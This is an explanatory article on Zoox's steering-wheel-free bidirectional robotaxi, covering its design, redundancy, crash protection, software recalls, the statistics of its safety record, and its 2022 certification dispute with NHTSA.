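# The Zoox robotaxi: a two-way vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals

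## The vehicle and the reasons for its design

Zoox, a company in Foster City, California, builds an electric driverless taxi, or robotaxi, and runs the taxi service itself. Tim Kentley-Klay, a designer from Melbourne, and Jesse Levinson, a Stanford researcher, founded it in 2014, according to the trade magazine Car Design News. Amazon bought Zoox in June 2020. The price was $1.2 billion, according to Axios' *Zoox unveils a modern stagecoach for the driverless era*. On 14 December 2020 Zoox showed its vehicle in public, a symmetrical box on four wheels in which four passengers sit face to face. It has no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat, and it is bidirectional, meaning that it drives normally with either end leading.

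An automated driving system (ADS) drives the vehicle. It consists of the hardware and software that work out where the vehicle is, detect what is around it, predict how other road users will move, and plan and follow a path. An ADS operates only within its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather and times of day) for which its developer designed it. For example, an ADS that copes well with dry city streets may be useless on an icy mountain road.

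The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and enforces the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), numbered rules on brakes, lamps, glazing, crash protection and other matters. Every vehicle sold or put into commerce in the US must meet them unless NHTSA exempts it. Under a system called self-certification, manufacturers declare that their own vehicles comply, and no official approves a new model beforehand. According to a letter from Zoox (2022) to the agency, the manufacturer must take reasonable care but need not submit test results, and NHTSA can check the vehicle afterwards.

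Many of these rules date from a time when every car had a driver. FMVSS 135, for instance, requires a brake pedal, which Zoox left out because the vehicle is "designed never to be operated by a human driver" (NHTSA, Federal Register, 2026). Zoox first certified the vehicle as compliant, but NHTSA disputed that. The vehicle now operates under a two-year NHTSA exemption from parts of eight standards, effective 31 July 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). The FMVSS contain no test of how well an ADS drives. NHTSA is working on requirements for automated vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

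### Size, speed and battery

At the unveiling, Zoox (2020) said the vehicle was 3.63 m long, with a 133 kWh battery, up to 16 hours of running on one charge and a top speed of 75 mph (121 km/h). A later brochure, Zoox's *The robotaxi designed around you* (2025), adds a height of 1.94 m and a turning circle of 8.4 m, and gives the same top speed for both directions. The vehicle is tall but very short in length, more than half a metre shorter than a Volkswagen Golf. It is also fairly heavy. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), which lists the model as the "Zoox sedan", gives a gross weight rating (the most it may weigh fully loaded) of 3,000 kg.

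Inside, two benches, each seating two people, face each other across an open floor. The doors slide, so they do not swing out into passing cyclists. According to Amazon's account of a ride, they can open on either side. The vehicle needs doors on both sides because it may stop with either one against the kerb.

Over 16 hours, the 133 kWh battery can supply an average of about 8.3 kW, which has to power the motors, computers, sensors and air conditioning. Zoox states the endurance in hours, not miles. If the vehicle averaged 15 mph, including stops, it would cover 240 miles in that time and use about 0.55 kWh per mile, which is believable for a heavy vehicle with a large computer in stop-start traffic. At a steady 75 mph, it would cover 1,200 miles at 0.11 kWh per mile, far less than any ordinary electric car uses, so the 16-hour figure must describe slow city driving. The battery is so large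 because a taxi earns nothing while it charges, and 16 hours covers the day from early morning to late evening.

### Driving in both directions

Zoox's second safety report (2021) describes a vehicle that steers at both ends and can adjust its heading and its position in the lane separately. A car that steers only with its front wheels must turn right and then straighten up to move half a metre to the right.

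When the wheels at both ends turn the same way, the vehicle moves diagonally while its body stays parallel to the kerb. When they turn opposite ways, it corners more tightly. In the simplest geometry, which ignores tyre slip, a car with wheelbase L and front wheels turned by an angle δ follows a circle of radius L/tan δ, measured at the rear axle. If the rear wheels turn by the same angle in the opposite direction, the radius, measured at the middle of the car, halves to L/(2 tan δ). Zoox also claims that the vehicle stays within a few centimetres of its planned path, even in fast curves, but publishes no test data with the claim.

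To pick up passengers, the vehicle might approach with end A leading, turn all its wheels towards the kerb and move across into a gap that a conventional car would have to parallel-park into. The passengers board from the pavement side. The vehicle can then leave with either end leading. If end B leads, the white headlights at A turn into red tail lights, the red lights at B turn white, and the vehicle drives off the way it came. Shapiro writes in *Sustainable and Attainable*, a post for the chip maker NVIDIA, that the vehicle can also leave a driveway without reversing and switch direction at an unexpected road closure.

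The benefit of bidirectional driving depends on the location. In a driveway, an alley or a hotel forecourt, it removes the need for a three-point turn. On an ordinary two-way street, a vehicle at the right-hand kerb can also leave in the opposite direction without turning around, but it still has to cross to the far lane.

Parts found at only one end of a normal car must be at both ends of this one or change their role. When the vehicle switches direction, its lamps change colour and its indicators swap sides, because its left side becomes its right. Each end needs a full range of steering, whereas the few road vehicles with rear steering usually turn their rear wheels only slightly. The sensors must work equally well in both directions, and the airbag controller has to detect which way the vehicle is travelling. All this requires a lot of extra hardware, though the second steering system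 also serves as a backup.

### Sensors at the corners

The vehicle carries four kinds of sensor. Cameras supply colour and detail. Long-wave infrared cameras detect the heat that people and animals give off, so they work in the dark. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves and works better than the others in rain and spray. Lidar measures with laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional picture. The current version has 40 sensors in all, according to IT之家's *亚马逊推出升级版Zoox自动驾驶出租车* (2026).

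Zoox groups them in pods at the four corners, each with a 270-degree view. A pod on a corner can look everywhere except back across the vehicle's own body, which blocks the remaining quarter. Four views of 270 degrees add up to 1,080, three times a full circle, so three pods cover any distant object whatever its direction. If one pod fails, at least two still cover it. Close in, the margin is thinner. A child standing against the middle of one flank is in view of only the two pods on that side, and the loss of either leaves one. (This is idealised geometry. The 270 degrees describes the pod as a whole, and Zoox does not break it down by type of sensor.)

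The corner position also lets a pod at the leading edge pass the end of a parked van before a driver's eyes would, which the brochure describes as seeing around corners. The brochure gives a range of more than 150 m in all directions, while Chu (2022), in *How Zoox Builds Autonomous Vehicles from the Wheels Up*, put it at "up to about 150 meters". The vehicle covers 150 m in roughly 7.5 seconds at 45 mph and 4.5 seconds at 75 mph.

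Chu, who worked on data analysis at Zoox, also wrote that the vehicle keeps its full view after losing a pod and can continue safely. The safety report gives a more cautious account, in which the vehicle first tries to clean a degraded sensor. It may also limit itself to driving in one direction, so that the weak sensor matters less, or it may slow down or stop. Both accounts can be true if the overlap is enough for some faults but not others, but Zoox has not published which faults it covers.

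### Backup systems

In an ordinary car, the driver is the last backup and can still turn the wheel with extra effort if the power steering fails. The Zoox robotaxi has no such fallback, so it uses duplicate hardware instead. The 2021 safety report describes the main arrangements.

| System | What the vehicle carries | What Zoox says happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage battery | Two packs, one under each bench | The faulty pack disconnects and the other powers everything |
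| Motors | A powertrain at each end; either battery can feed either one | The vehicle runs on one |
| Steering | A system at each end | The other end steers |
| Brakes | Two control units, and a parking brake with its own controller | Either unit works alone; the parking brake is the last resort |
| Low-voltage supply | Two converters and two 12-volt packs | The 12-volt packs let the vehicle pull over, flash its hazard lights and open its doors |
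| Motion control | A main and a backup computer on separate power | Either can manage steering and speed |

Zoox distinguishes fail-safe systems, which do no harm when they break, from fail-operational systems, which keep working. The company aspires to the second "as much as possible", so that passengers still reach their destination if a battery pack under the seat dies. The low-voltage row is the weakest. If both main packs failed, the motors would have no power and the vehicle would presumably have to coast to the roadside, which would be little help if it were already stopped at a junction.

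Duplicate hardware does not protect against software mistakes, because both computers would make the same mistake. To guard against these, Zoox (2026) describes a separate collision check, which examines each planned path with its own perception and algorithms and can intervene. Zoox does not state how often it intervenes or whether it uses the same sensors as the main system.

The same document, a summary of the company's safety case, describes methods in detail but contains few numbers. Zoox follows ISO 26262, the industry's standard for electronic safety, and rates each hazard by how critical it is, but the summary includes neither the ratings nor any failure rates. It also omits how fast or how far the vehicle may go on one steering system. In the 2021 report, freedom from single points of failure is described only as a "design objective". Public documents show that the design includes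 the second parts, but they do not give an outsider enough information to work out how likely both are to fail together.

Some information about the vehicle is not public because it is commercially confidential. In 2022, for example, NHTSA asked Zoox whether its two-way vehicle could go in reverse, and the answer is blacked out in the public copy of the reply.

### A new vehicle or a converted one

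Zoox could have avoided much of this work by fitting an ADS to existing cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, built its service this way, using cars such as the Jaguar I-Pace. Those cars keep their steering wheels and pedals, and their manufacturers had already certified them.

Levinson justified designing a new vehicle by telling Fortune (2025) that "cars that have been designed over the last 100 years are for humans", meaning human drivers. A converted car keeps an unneeded driver's seat and the dashboard in front of it. Its body shape determines where sensors can go, and it has a distinct front and back. A new design makes room for four equal seats, puts the sensors where they have the best view, and includes duplicate steering and power systems from the start. eWeek's *Zoox Robotaxi Refresh Hinges on NHTSA Decision for Driverless Design* adds Zoox's argument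 that a fleet could run more efficiently if its vehicles never had to turn around. Levinson told Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) that Amazon would not have bought Zoox without the vehicle.

In the same interview he expected Zoox to spend "double-digit billions" to scale the technology up. The company has to run its own factory, a 220,000-square-foot plant in Hayward, California (Mathews, 2025). Because the vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, Zoox also needs a federal exemption that Waymo's current fleet does not. The exemption covers 2,500 vehicles a year. The plant would use up a year's allowance in 25 weeks at 100 vehicles a week, the rate Zoox says it can reach.

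A less obvious drawback of the design is that it complicates testing. New driving software needs road trials with a person ready to take over, and the robotaxi has no driver's seat. Although Zoox rejected converted cars for its robotaxi, it therefore keeps a second fleet of converted Toyota Highlanders for testing. Human drivers supervise each software release in these cars before Zoox clears it for driverless use. Zoox must also show that what it learns in the Highlanders holds for the robotaxi, which has a different shape and four-wheel steering.

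On the evidence so far, a driverless taxi service does not require a new kind of vehicle. TNW (2026) reported in June 2026 that Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities, while Zoox had about 50 vehicles and no paid rides. Vehicle design alone does not explain the gap, because Waymo started years earlier. Still, the gap leaves Zoox to prove that its layout can pay for itself through cheaper rides or happier passengers. That depends on operating costs and production volumes that the company has yet to demonstrate.

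### When the vehicle gets stuck

A human taxi driver answers questions, waves to police officers, edges around badly parked lorries and, if the car breaks down, pushes it to the side of the road. Zoox splits these jobs among several people, none of whom are on board.

Passengers can talk to staff over an audio link at any time. For trouble on the road, Zoox has a remote assistance service called TeleGuidance, in which a trained person elsewhere advises or stops the vehicle but does not drive it. When the software cannot resolve a situation, it sends a request. An assistant views the vehicle's sensor feed and approves or suggests another route, and the ADS then decides how to drive it. According to EVMagz, the connection uses three cellular modems, so a gap in one network's coverage need not disconnect the vehicle.

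When NHTSA (2025) allowed demonstration rides in August 2025, it required somewhat more than advice on request. An attentive assistant had to be on duty at all times, ready to make any vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over. Zoox had to report every loss of connection longer than 15 seconds, and every case in which a vehicle stood in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and needed outside help to continue. The published text of the letter sets no limit on how many vehicles one assistant may watch. This matters a good deal if a power cut darkens every traffic signal in a district, because many vehicles could need help at once.

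If advice fails, the ADS tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop in as safe a place as it can reach. Somebody then has to move the vehicle. NHTSA permitted remote driving, which Zoox calls "Rovebot operation", only for recovery, repositioning and other short tasks in the field. It also required Zoox to have staff who could travel to any vehicle and use this method to move it out of the way. Zoox staff therefore sometimes drive the robotaxi, but not with passengers on an ordinary trip.

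Zoox's robotaxi is a Level 4 vehicle, although Shapiro's 2020 post called it "one of the first level 5 robotaxis". The levels come from SAE International, an engineering society whose scale of driving automation runs from 0 to 5. At Level 4, an ADS does all the driving and handles its own failures, but only within its operational design domain. A Level 5 system has no such boundary and could drive wherever, and in whatever weather, a competent person could. Zoox's robotaxi finds its position on a map prepared in advance, Zoox assesses its safety for a defined domain, and NHTSA in 2025 confined it to listed areas and reasonable weather. No robotaxi in service anywhere is Level 5. A Level 4 vehicle that never called for remote assistance would still be Level 4, because the levels don't depend on it.

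### The version of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 Zoox presented a revised vehicle that it describes as "production-intent", meaning the design it plans to build in quantity. Awan (2026) reported in *Zoox unveils next-gen robotaxi* that comments from half a million riders had influenced the revision. The vehicle still has two-way driving, four-wheel steering, facing seats, no manual driving controls and a top speed of 75 mph.

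Most of the revisions concern wear and comfort. The seats and headrests have more padding, the cup holders are larger, and grooves in the charging pad stop phones from sliding. Aloe-green seats and stone-grey trim replace a darker cabin, partly to help passengers spot phones they have left behind, which are expensive to return without a driver.

Two exterior changes matter more for safety. Zoox moved and enlarged the reflectors to make the vehicle easier to see. It also added a speaker and microphone at the door for two-way audio. A firefighter who needs the robotaxi moved has no driver to ask, and Quartz (2026) described the audio as a help in coordinating with emergency crews, as well as a direct line to the support team for riders.

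## Crash protection and the safety record on the road

Zoox describes its safety work as "Prevent and Protect", meaning avoiding crashes and limiting injuries when they happen. The two goals need different evidence. A few crash tests can show whether the airbags work, but measuring how often the ADS crashes requires a very large number of miles.

### Facing the crash and facing away

Suppose the vehicle hits a wall while driving with end A in front. The body stops, but the passengers keep moving towards A. The two on the bench at end B face forward, so they pitch into their belts, as the driver of an ordinary car would. The two on the bench at end A face backward, so they sink into their seats. When end B leads, the benches swap roles, so every seat needs both kinds of protection.

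In an ordinary car, a collision from behind presses everyone into the seat backs. The robotaxi also differs here. If a lorry runs into end B while the vehicle is stationary, the vehicle lurches towards A, and the half of the passengers who sit at end A, facing B, pitch forward much as they would in a head-on collision.

In the US government's frontal crash test, a car hits a fixed barrier at 35 mph, or 15.6 m/s. If the crumpling bodywork and some give in the belt and airbag let a passenger come to rest over 0.6 m, the average deceleration is v²/2d = 15.6²/1.2, or about 203 m/s², roughly 21 times gravity. For a 75 kg person, that means a force of about 15 kN, roughly the weight of a family car.

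A passenger facing the crash takes its force through a belt across the chest and pelvis, then through an airbag. The neck has to hold the head back until the airbag catches it. For a passenger facing away, the seat back spreads the force from hips to head, and the neck does little as long as the headrest is close behind the head. Babies ride facing backwards for this reason, because they have heavy heads and weak necks.

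The case for seating adults backwards is less settled. The seat back must hold far more weight than a baby's without folding. If it tilts too far, the passenger slides up it and their head may rise above the headrest. Seat backs in ordinary cars mostly have to withstand rear-end collisions, which tend to be milder than head-on ones. Hardly any cars carry adults backwards, so there are few real crashes to learn from.

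Facing benches add hazards. Passengers facing away from an impact sit at the end that takes it, and anything loose on the opposite bench, such as a laptop or an unbelted person, flies towards their faces. The vehicle is also only 3.63 m long and must fit a crumple zone at each end, with two benches and legroom in between. Zoox's 2021 safety report gives no figure for the crush space because it left the structural energy absorbers for a later report.

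### Airbags without a dashboard

An airbag needs something to push against. In an ordinary car, the front airbags brace against the steering wheel or the dashboard. The robotaxi has neither, and its passengers face each other across an open floor.

Zoox describes five types of airbag that share the work:

| Airbag | Where it deploys | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe curtain | Around the cabin | Gives the frontal airbags a stable surface to press against |
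| Frontal | Down from the ceiling, in front of each seat | Catches the head, neck and chest of a passenger moving forward |
| Rear | Behind the headrests at the end that takes the impact | Keeps debris out of the cabin |
| Side head | Down from the ceiling, between seat and window | Protects the head and neck in a side impact |
| Seat side | Inside the side of each seat | Pushes the seat surface against the body to hold the passenger in place |

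In the collision with the wall, the passengers at end B would need the frontal airbags with the horseshoe curtain behind them. Each frontal airbag has two sections with a pocket between them that supports the head and neck. The passengers at end A would rely mainly on their seat backs, with the rear airbags behind the headrests to stop objects such as broken glass. A control unit uses the vehicle's direction and speed and the severity of the impact to determine which airbags to fire and in what order.

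Seat belts matter more than usual because an unbelted passenger endangers the person opposite. The vehicle does not set off until it passes three checks: a seat sensor detects a passenger, a switch in the buckle confirms that the belt is fastened, and an infrared camera looks for a coded pattern on the webbing. The camera can detect when someone has buckled up with the chest strap behind their back. These checks are sensible, but Zoox describes them only as a condition for starting a trip, which leaves the problem of passengers who unbuckle on the way.

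The system also tightens the belts before a collision to bring passengers into the best position for the airbags, but only if the ADS predicts the collision.

In theory, the design addresses the problem created by the vehicle's geometry. Axios' *The robotaxi era will require a rethinking of vehicle safety* (2021) went further and stated that riders "are equally protected, whether facing forward or backward". To support that claim, Zoox would have to publish injury measurements from crash-test dummies in both positions, but the safety report includes none.

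### One hundred innovations and five stars

When the vehicle was unveiled, Amazon announced "more than 100 safety innovations that do not exist in conventional cars", and Levinson promised "the equivalent of five-star crash safety protections for all four seats" in Assembly Magazine's *Amazon Subsidiary Unveils Autonomous Urban Taxi*.

The number 100 means little, because Zoox counts any new feature meant to avoid crashes or protect people inside or outside the vehicle, whether or not it has been shown to work. The 2021 report covers nine innovations, which Zoox divides into more than 30 features, so the total depends on how finely one counts. Some of the features are also less novel than the slogan implies. Several luxury cars have tightened seat belts before an expected crash since the early 2000s. The horseshoe airbag is new in a way that most of the list may not be, and it would deserve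 attention on its own.

The five-star claim is more serious because five stars has a definite meaning. NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program crash-tests a selection of new models each year and awards up to five stars to help buyers compare them. Its frontal test rates the driver's seat and the front passenger's. Zoox says it evaluates all four seats by the programme's measures because each is equally likely to be occupied. This goal is demanding, and it is reasonable for a taxi.

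Crash protection equivalent to a five-star rating is still a goal for Zoox. When the company unveiled the vehicle in 2020, it spoke as if the vehicle already had this protection. In the safety report a year later, Mark Rosekind, then Zoox's chief safety innovation officer and a former head of NHTSA, wrote that "we intend to provide" the equivalent of five stars. The report contains no star rating from NHTSA or any other tester. NHTSA also has little reason to rate the vehicle, because it is not for sale.

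Little is public about the physical tests, and the two accounts cited here give no results. EVMagz reported that Zoox finished a first round of crash tests on an early version in 2019 and used the data to improve the later version. In Electrek, Markus Jost, a senior manager for vehicle safety, said Zoox had applied the FMVSS performance requirements to its "rear seating positions", which sets "a higher bar than in a conventional vehicle".

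Zoox supported its 2025 exemption application with nine appendices and later answered further questions, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). The public docket holds only redacted versions of this material. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* describes the resulting exemption, which covers parts of two occupant protection standards, FMVSS 201 and 208. Outsiders therefore have to rely on NHTSA's judgement of crash evidence they cannot fully check.

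### Five recalls, all of software

Much more evidence is available on crash avoidance, because Zoox has to report crashes and defects to NHTSA. In its 2021 report, the company argues for the ADS by attributing 94% of US crashes to human choice or error, and expects that "removing these mistakes will save thousands of lives". Even if the figure is right, it describes crashes with people at the wheel, and an ADS that removes their mistakes also makes different ones.

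Zoox recalled its software five times between March 2025 and July 2026. None of the five concerned the body, brakes, steering or airbags.

| Date filed | Vehicles | Fault | Where the problem came to light | Fix complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2025 | 258 | Braking needlessly hard | Converted test cars | 7 November 2024 |
| 1 May 2025 | 270 | Wrongly predicting, above 40 mph, that a car edging out of a driveway will keep going | Robotaxi | 17 April 2025 |
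| 22 May 2025 | 270 | Losing track of a person lying beside a stopped or barely moving vehicle | Robotaxi | 21 May 2025 |
| 22 December 2025 | 332 | Crossing lane lines needlessly at or near intersections | Robotaxi | 19 December 2025 |
| 16 July 2026 | 105 | Failing to detect and respond to heavy smoke | Robotaxi | 15 July 2026 |

The term "recall" is slightly misleading because no customer has to take a car to a garage. Zoox owns every vehicle and updates the software itself, and in all five cases it had installed the fix before it filed the recall. The filings are useful mainly as a public account of what went wrong.

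The converted Toyota Highlanders and the robotaxis run related software, so a fault in one fleet usually led Zoox to update both. The first four recalls covered both kinds of vehicle, and the last covered only robotaxis.

The recall over hard braking took the longest to settle. On 24 April 2024, in Las Vegas, a Zoox test car braked harder than necessary for a cyclist alongside, and a motorcyclist trying to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later, in San Francisco, another test car wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle approaching fast from behind. It braked hard, and the motorcycle hit it. Both cars were converted Toyotas with safety drivers. NHTSA opened an investigation on 10 May.

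According to the chronology on NHTSA's website, Zoox at first resisted calling this a defect, as it considered the situations rare and their severity low. It filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position". It also told the agency that neither problem had recurred after April 2024, and that neither had occurred in the robotaxis.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved vulnerable road users, meaning people not protected by a car body, such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The agency closed the case on 31 March 2025, after Zoox presented data showing that the update had resolved the problem.

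Good brakes do not help when the robotaxi is hit from behind, and they may make the crash worse. Zoox says the robotaxi's independent brakes and active suspension shorten its stopping distance, although the 2021 report gives no distance. A shorter stop is useful when there is something ahead, but braking hard when the road is clear gives the driver behind less room for no benefit. A collision from behind also throws half of the robotaxi's passengers forward.

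Hard braking can also injure people without a collision, and a count of crashes would not include those injuries. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reported that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres had injured test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, some of whom needed months off work.

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the automated driving system had assigned too much confidence to a prediction. When a car pulls slowly out of a driveway and then stops, the software might predict that it will continue into the lane and plan a path on that basis. It may then be too late for the robotaxi to avoid the stationary car.

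Zoox stopped all driverless driving the same day. Simulations then suggested that the fault arose only above 40 mph, so two days later the company resumed in areas with lower speeds. The response was quick and fairly careful. The crash resulted from a kind of error that duplicate hardware cannot catch.

One month later, in San Francisco, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider, whose minor injuries came from the first impact. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) says the fault occurred at speeds below 0.5 m/s, when the ADS could lose track of a person lying at certain spots against the vehicle. Zoox again paused the driverless fleet, this time for almost two weeks.

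This is probably the most alarming of the five faults. A human driver who felt a thump would get out and look. Zoox points out that a separate system detects impacts and alerts the remote assistance team, but in this case the robotaxi started moving anyway. The fix was a software update, which suggests that the sensors could detect the rider but the software did not retain that information.

On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi turned right too widely, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped there briefly. Zoox then found 62 needless lane crossings in its driving data up to 5 December, none of which led to a collision. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox attributes the crossings to double-parked vehicles that the software had mislabelled, unexpected route changes and clumsy attempts to keep out of the way of cross traffic.

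Zoox reported no pause in driving this time. A partial fix came on 7 November and a fuller one on 19 December, 115 days after the first event. Continuing to drive may have been a fair decision, since a brief stop over the line is usually harmless and nobody was hurt. But a vehicle stopped in front of oncoming traffic depends on other drivers to notice it, and 62 crossings in about 100 days is a recurring problem. Zoox gave no mileage for the period, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. It also didn't separate robotaxi crossings from those by test cars.

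On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid firefighters at work. The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the fire in Las Vegas. The firefighters had not yet put out cones. The vehicle braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and a remote assistant then guided it back out. Afterwards, the firefighters put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that this is the only such event it has had.

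A single event with no injuries might not have led to a recall at another time. The week before, the top US vehicle safety official had warned the whole industry of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Even a human driver who had never seen a street full of smoke would probably guess that there was a fire.

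The robotaxi has few known faults. Collisions with a car and a scooter rider led to recalls, and in most cases Zoox found the cause and changed the software within weeks. The body and mechanical parts have a clean record, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because none of these incidents was a severe crash with passengers aboard or a serious test of the airbags.

### What three million miles can prove

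None of the five recalls involved a death. Suppose that the robotaxi has caused or suffered none at all. How much would that prove?

By early August 2026 the robotaxis had driven more than 3 million miles on public roads and carried nearly a million riders, according to Axios. The US death rate in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, by the estimate in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). Over the same distance, human drivers would be expected to produce

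3,000,000 × 1.10 / 100,000,000 = 0.033 deaths.

That is about one death for every 30 fleets of this size. If deaths occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance that average human drivers would also have had no deaths is e^−0.033, or about 97%. For drivers ten times as dangerous, the chance would still be e^−0.33, or 72%.

At the usual 95% confidence level, a record of no deaths in 3 million miles rules out only death rates above about 3 divided by 3 million, or 100 deaths per 100 million miles. That limit is some 91 times the human rate, though nobody thinks the robotaxi is anywhere near that dangerous.

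To show with 95% confidence that it is safer than the average driver, Zoox would need to drive about 272 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate of deaths per mile). Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 220 million miles by August 2026, which would fall a little short even without a death. Zoox would need about 90 years at 3 million miles a year, or 15 months with 2,500 vehicles each covering 240 miles a day, about the most that a 16-hour day of city driving allows. A single death would increase the number of miles needed.

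The choice of death rate makes little difference. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate at 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which raises the distance to about 303 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* puts it at 1.12 for the first half of the year, which lowers the distance to about 267 million miles. The council is a non-profit group whose counts run somewhat higher than NHTSA's.

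The type of driving matters more. The national rate includes fast rural roads, drunk drivers and motorcycles, while the robotaxi keeps to mapped city streets in reasonable weather. A sober driver in a modern car on those streets would have a lower death rate than the average, so a fair comparison would give Zoox a lower rate to beat, and it would take more miles to show that it had. But when two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate spreads that death over the miles of both cars, while a tally for Zoox would count it in full against Zoox's miles alone, which would make Zoox look worse by comparison.

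Injuries and minor crashes are far more common than deaths, so tracking them would show sooner whether the robotaxi is safer than human drivers. Zoox would have to publish the robotaxi's crashes by severity and its miles driven, separately from those of its Toyota test vehicles, and compare the crash rates with those of human drivers on the same streets.

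## The 2022 claim that the vehicle met federal standards

The robotaxi must comply with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), no matter how many miles it drives safely. On 30 June 2022, Zoox certified that it did, attaching a certification label and an identification number to a robotaxi. A three-year dispute followed over whether a vehicle that lacks a part named in a rule can still comply by serving the rule's purpose.

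The certification label at first covered a single vehicle, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), the summary that opened the agency's later investigation. Zoox had no buyer or dealer to certify the vehicle to, but it attached the label and announced the certification in July 2022. It had tested prototypes since 2018 and spent the 18 months after the unveiling on physical tests against the standards, hiring many of the laboratories that NHTSA uses. In spring 2022, it had told the agency that it planned to certify the vehicle and invited officials to Foster City.

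Applying for an exemption would have been more usual, but it was not easy. NHTSA's programme for demonstrations then handled only imported vehicles, and NHTSA exempted 347 of those with an ADS between 2016 and 2024. A US manufacturer could apply for a commercial exemption under Part 555, but NHTSA had never granted one to a driverless passenger vehicle, according to *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025), a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Unlike a valid certification, a Part 555 exemption also expires and limits the number of vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case, called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying the vehicle when it could have sought an exemption.

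### Twenty questions

On 6 September 2022 NHTSA demanded an explanation in its *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, which contains 20 numbered requests. A company officer had to answer them under oath by 7 November. An incomplete or untruthful answer could cost up to $24,423 a day, to a maximum of about $122 million.

NHTSA made its skepticism clear in several of the requests. It pointed out that it had already ruled out certifying a vehicle without a brake pedal, and asked how Zoox had certified one. It also cited its March 2022 rule, which adapted the crash-protection standards to vehicles without manual controls. In that rule, it had warned that other standards would probably need changes too before anyone could build a vehicle for sale that only an ADS could drive. NHTSA asked how Zoox had certified its vehicle without those changes or an exemption.

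### Zoox's argument

Zoox replied on the last permitted day. It began with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the statute behind the FMVSS, which defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for "performance". Zoox took this to mean that NHTSA should specify what a vehicle must achieve and leave the choice of parts to the manufacturer. The Act also requires the agency to consider whether a standard is appropriate for the type of vehicle, so each requirement needs a link to a safety need. That link is clear for a limit on stopping distance but weak for a compulsory brake pedal if nobody on board is supposed to brake.

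Zoox then turned to testing. In 2016 NHTSA had told Google that a manufacturer could not certify a vehicle unless the agency could check it by its own test procedures. This was a serious obstacle for driverless cars. The FMVSS 126 test for electronic stability control, for example, uses a machine to turn the steering wheel, so a car without a steering wheel could not take it. NHTSA (2020) withdrew the 2016 position in a December 2020 notice, and manufacturers could again rely on simulation, engineering analysis or their own tests, provided they took reasonable care.

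Zoox said it had needed little of this freedom. By its count, it followed NHTSA's published procedures exactly for 20 standards and with minor adjustments for four. For another three, it devised its own way of applying the controls but otherwise followed the procedure. Zoox did not name these three in the public part of its reply, but the brake standard is an obvious candidate because its road tests call for set forces on a pedal.

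The boldest part of the argument concerned old wording and new technology. Zoox cited letters in which NHTSA had read its rules flexibly:

- In 1997 a manufacturer asked about electronic key cards, which the theft-protection standard, FMVSS 114, had not foreseen. NHTSA replied that "we must apply it as best we can to your system".
- In 1999 the agency considered a hybrid car whose engine stopped and restarted by itself. Read literally, FMVSS 102 ruled this out while the car was in gear. NHTSA announced that it would rewrite the rule and that, until then, it would apply the restriction only to starts by the driver.
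- In 2016 it told BMW that where FMVSS 114 required the service brake "to be depressed", the car itself could apply the brake in place of the driver's foot.

The hybrid letter best supports Zoox's claim, because NHTSA set aside the literal text of a rule when the design met the purpose of the rule. But in all three cases the agency interpreted the standards itself, in response to an enquiry. Zoox offered briefings but certified its vehicle on its own interpretation. The earlier cars also had some version of the part in question. The card worked as a key, and the BMW still had a brake pedal, whereas Zoox was asking NHTSA to accept that a part could be missing altogether.

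### NHTSA's argument

The December 2020 notice, published a week after the vehicle's unveiling, also contains the best statement of the case against Zoox. In it, NHTSA distinguished equipment used only in a test procedure from equipment that the standard itself requires. The stability test procedure uses a steering wheel, but a manufacturer may find another way to show that the car is stable. FMVSS 135, however, requires a foot control, and NHTSA wrote that a manufacturer who wanted to leave it out "must seek an exemption" unless the agency first changed the rule.

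Zoox almost certainly knew about the foot-control requirement. NHTSA (2019) had used it as the first example of a rule that impeded driverless vehicles, under the heading "Manual Control Required". In January 2021, Zoox filed a public comment disagreeing with the agency's position on FMVSS 135. It certified the vehicle 17 months later.

NHTSA also treats compliance and certification as separate duties. The vehicle must meet every applicable standard, and the manufacturer must take reasonable care before certifying that it does. A careful manufacturer that turns out to be wrong may escape a fine but still has to recall the vehicles. Zoox later relied on a claim of good faith, which defends the company's conduct but does not make the vehicle compliant.

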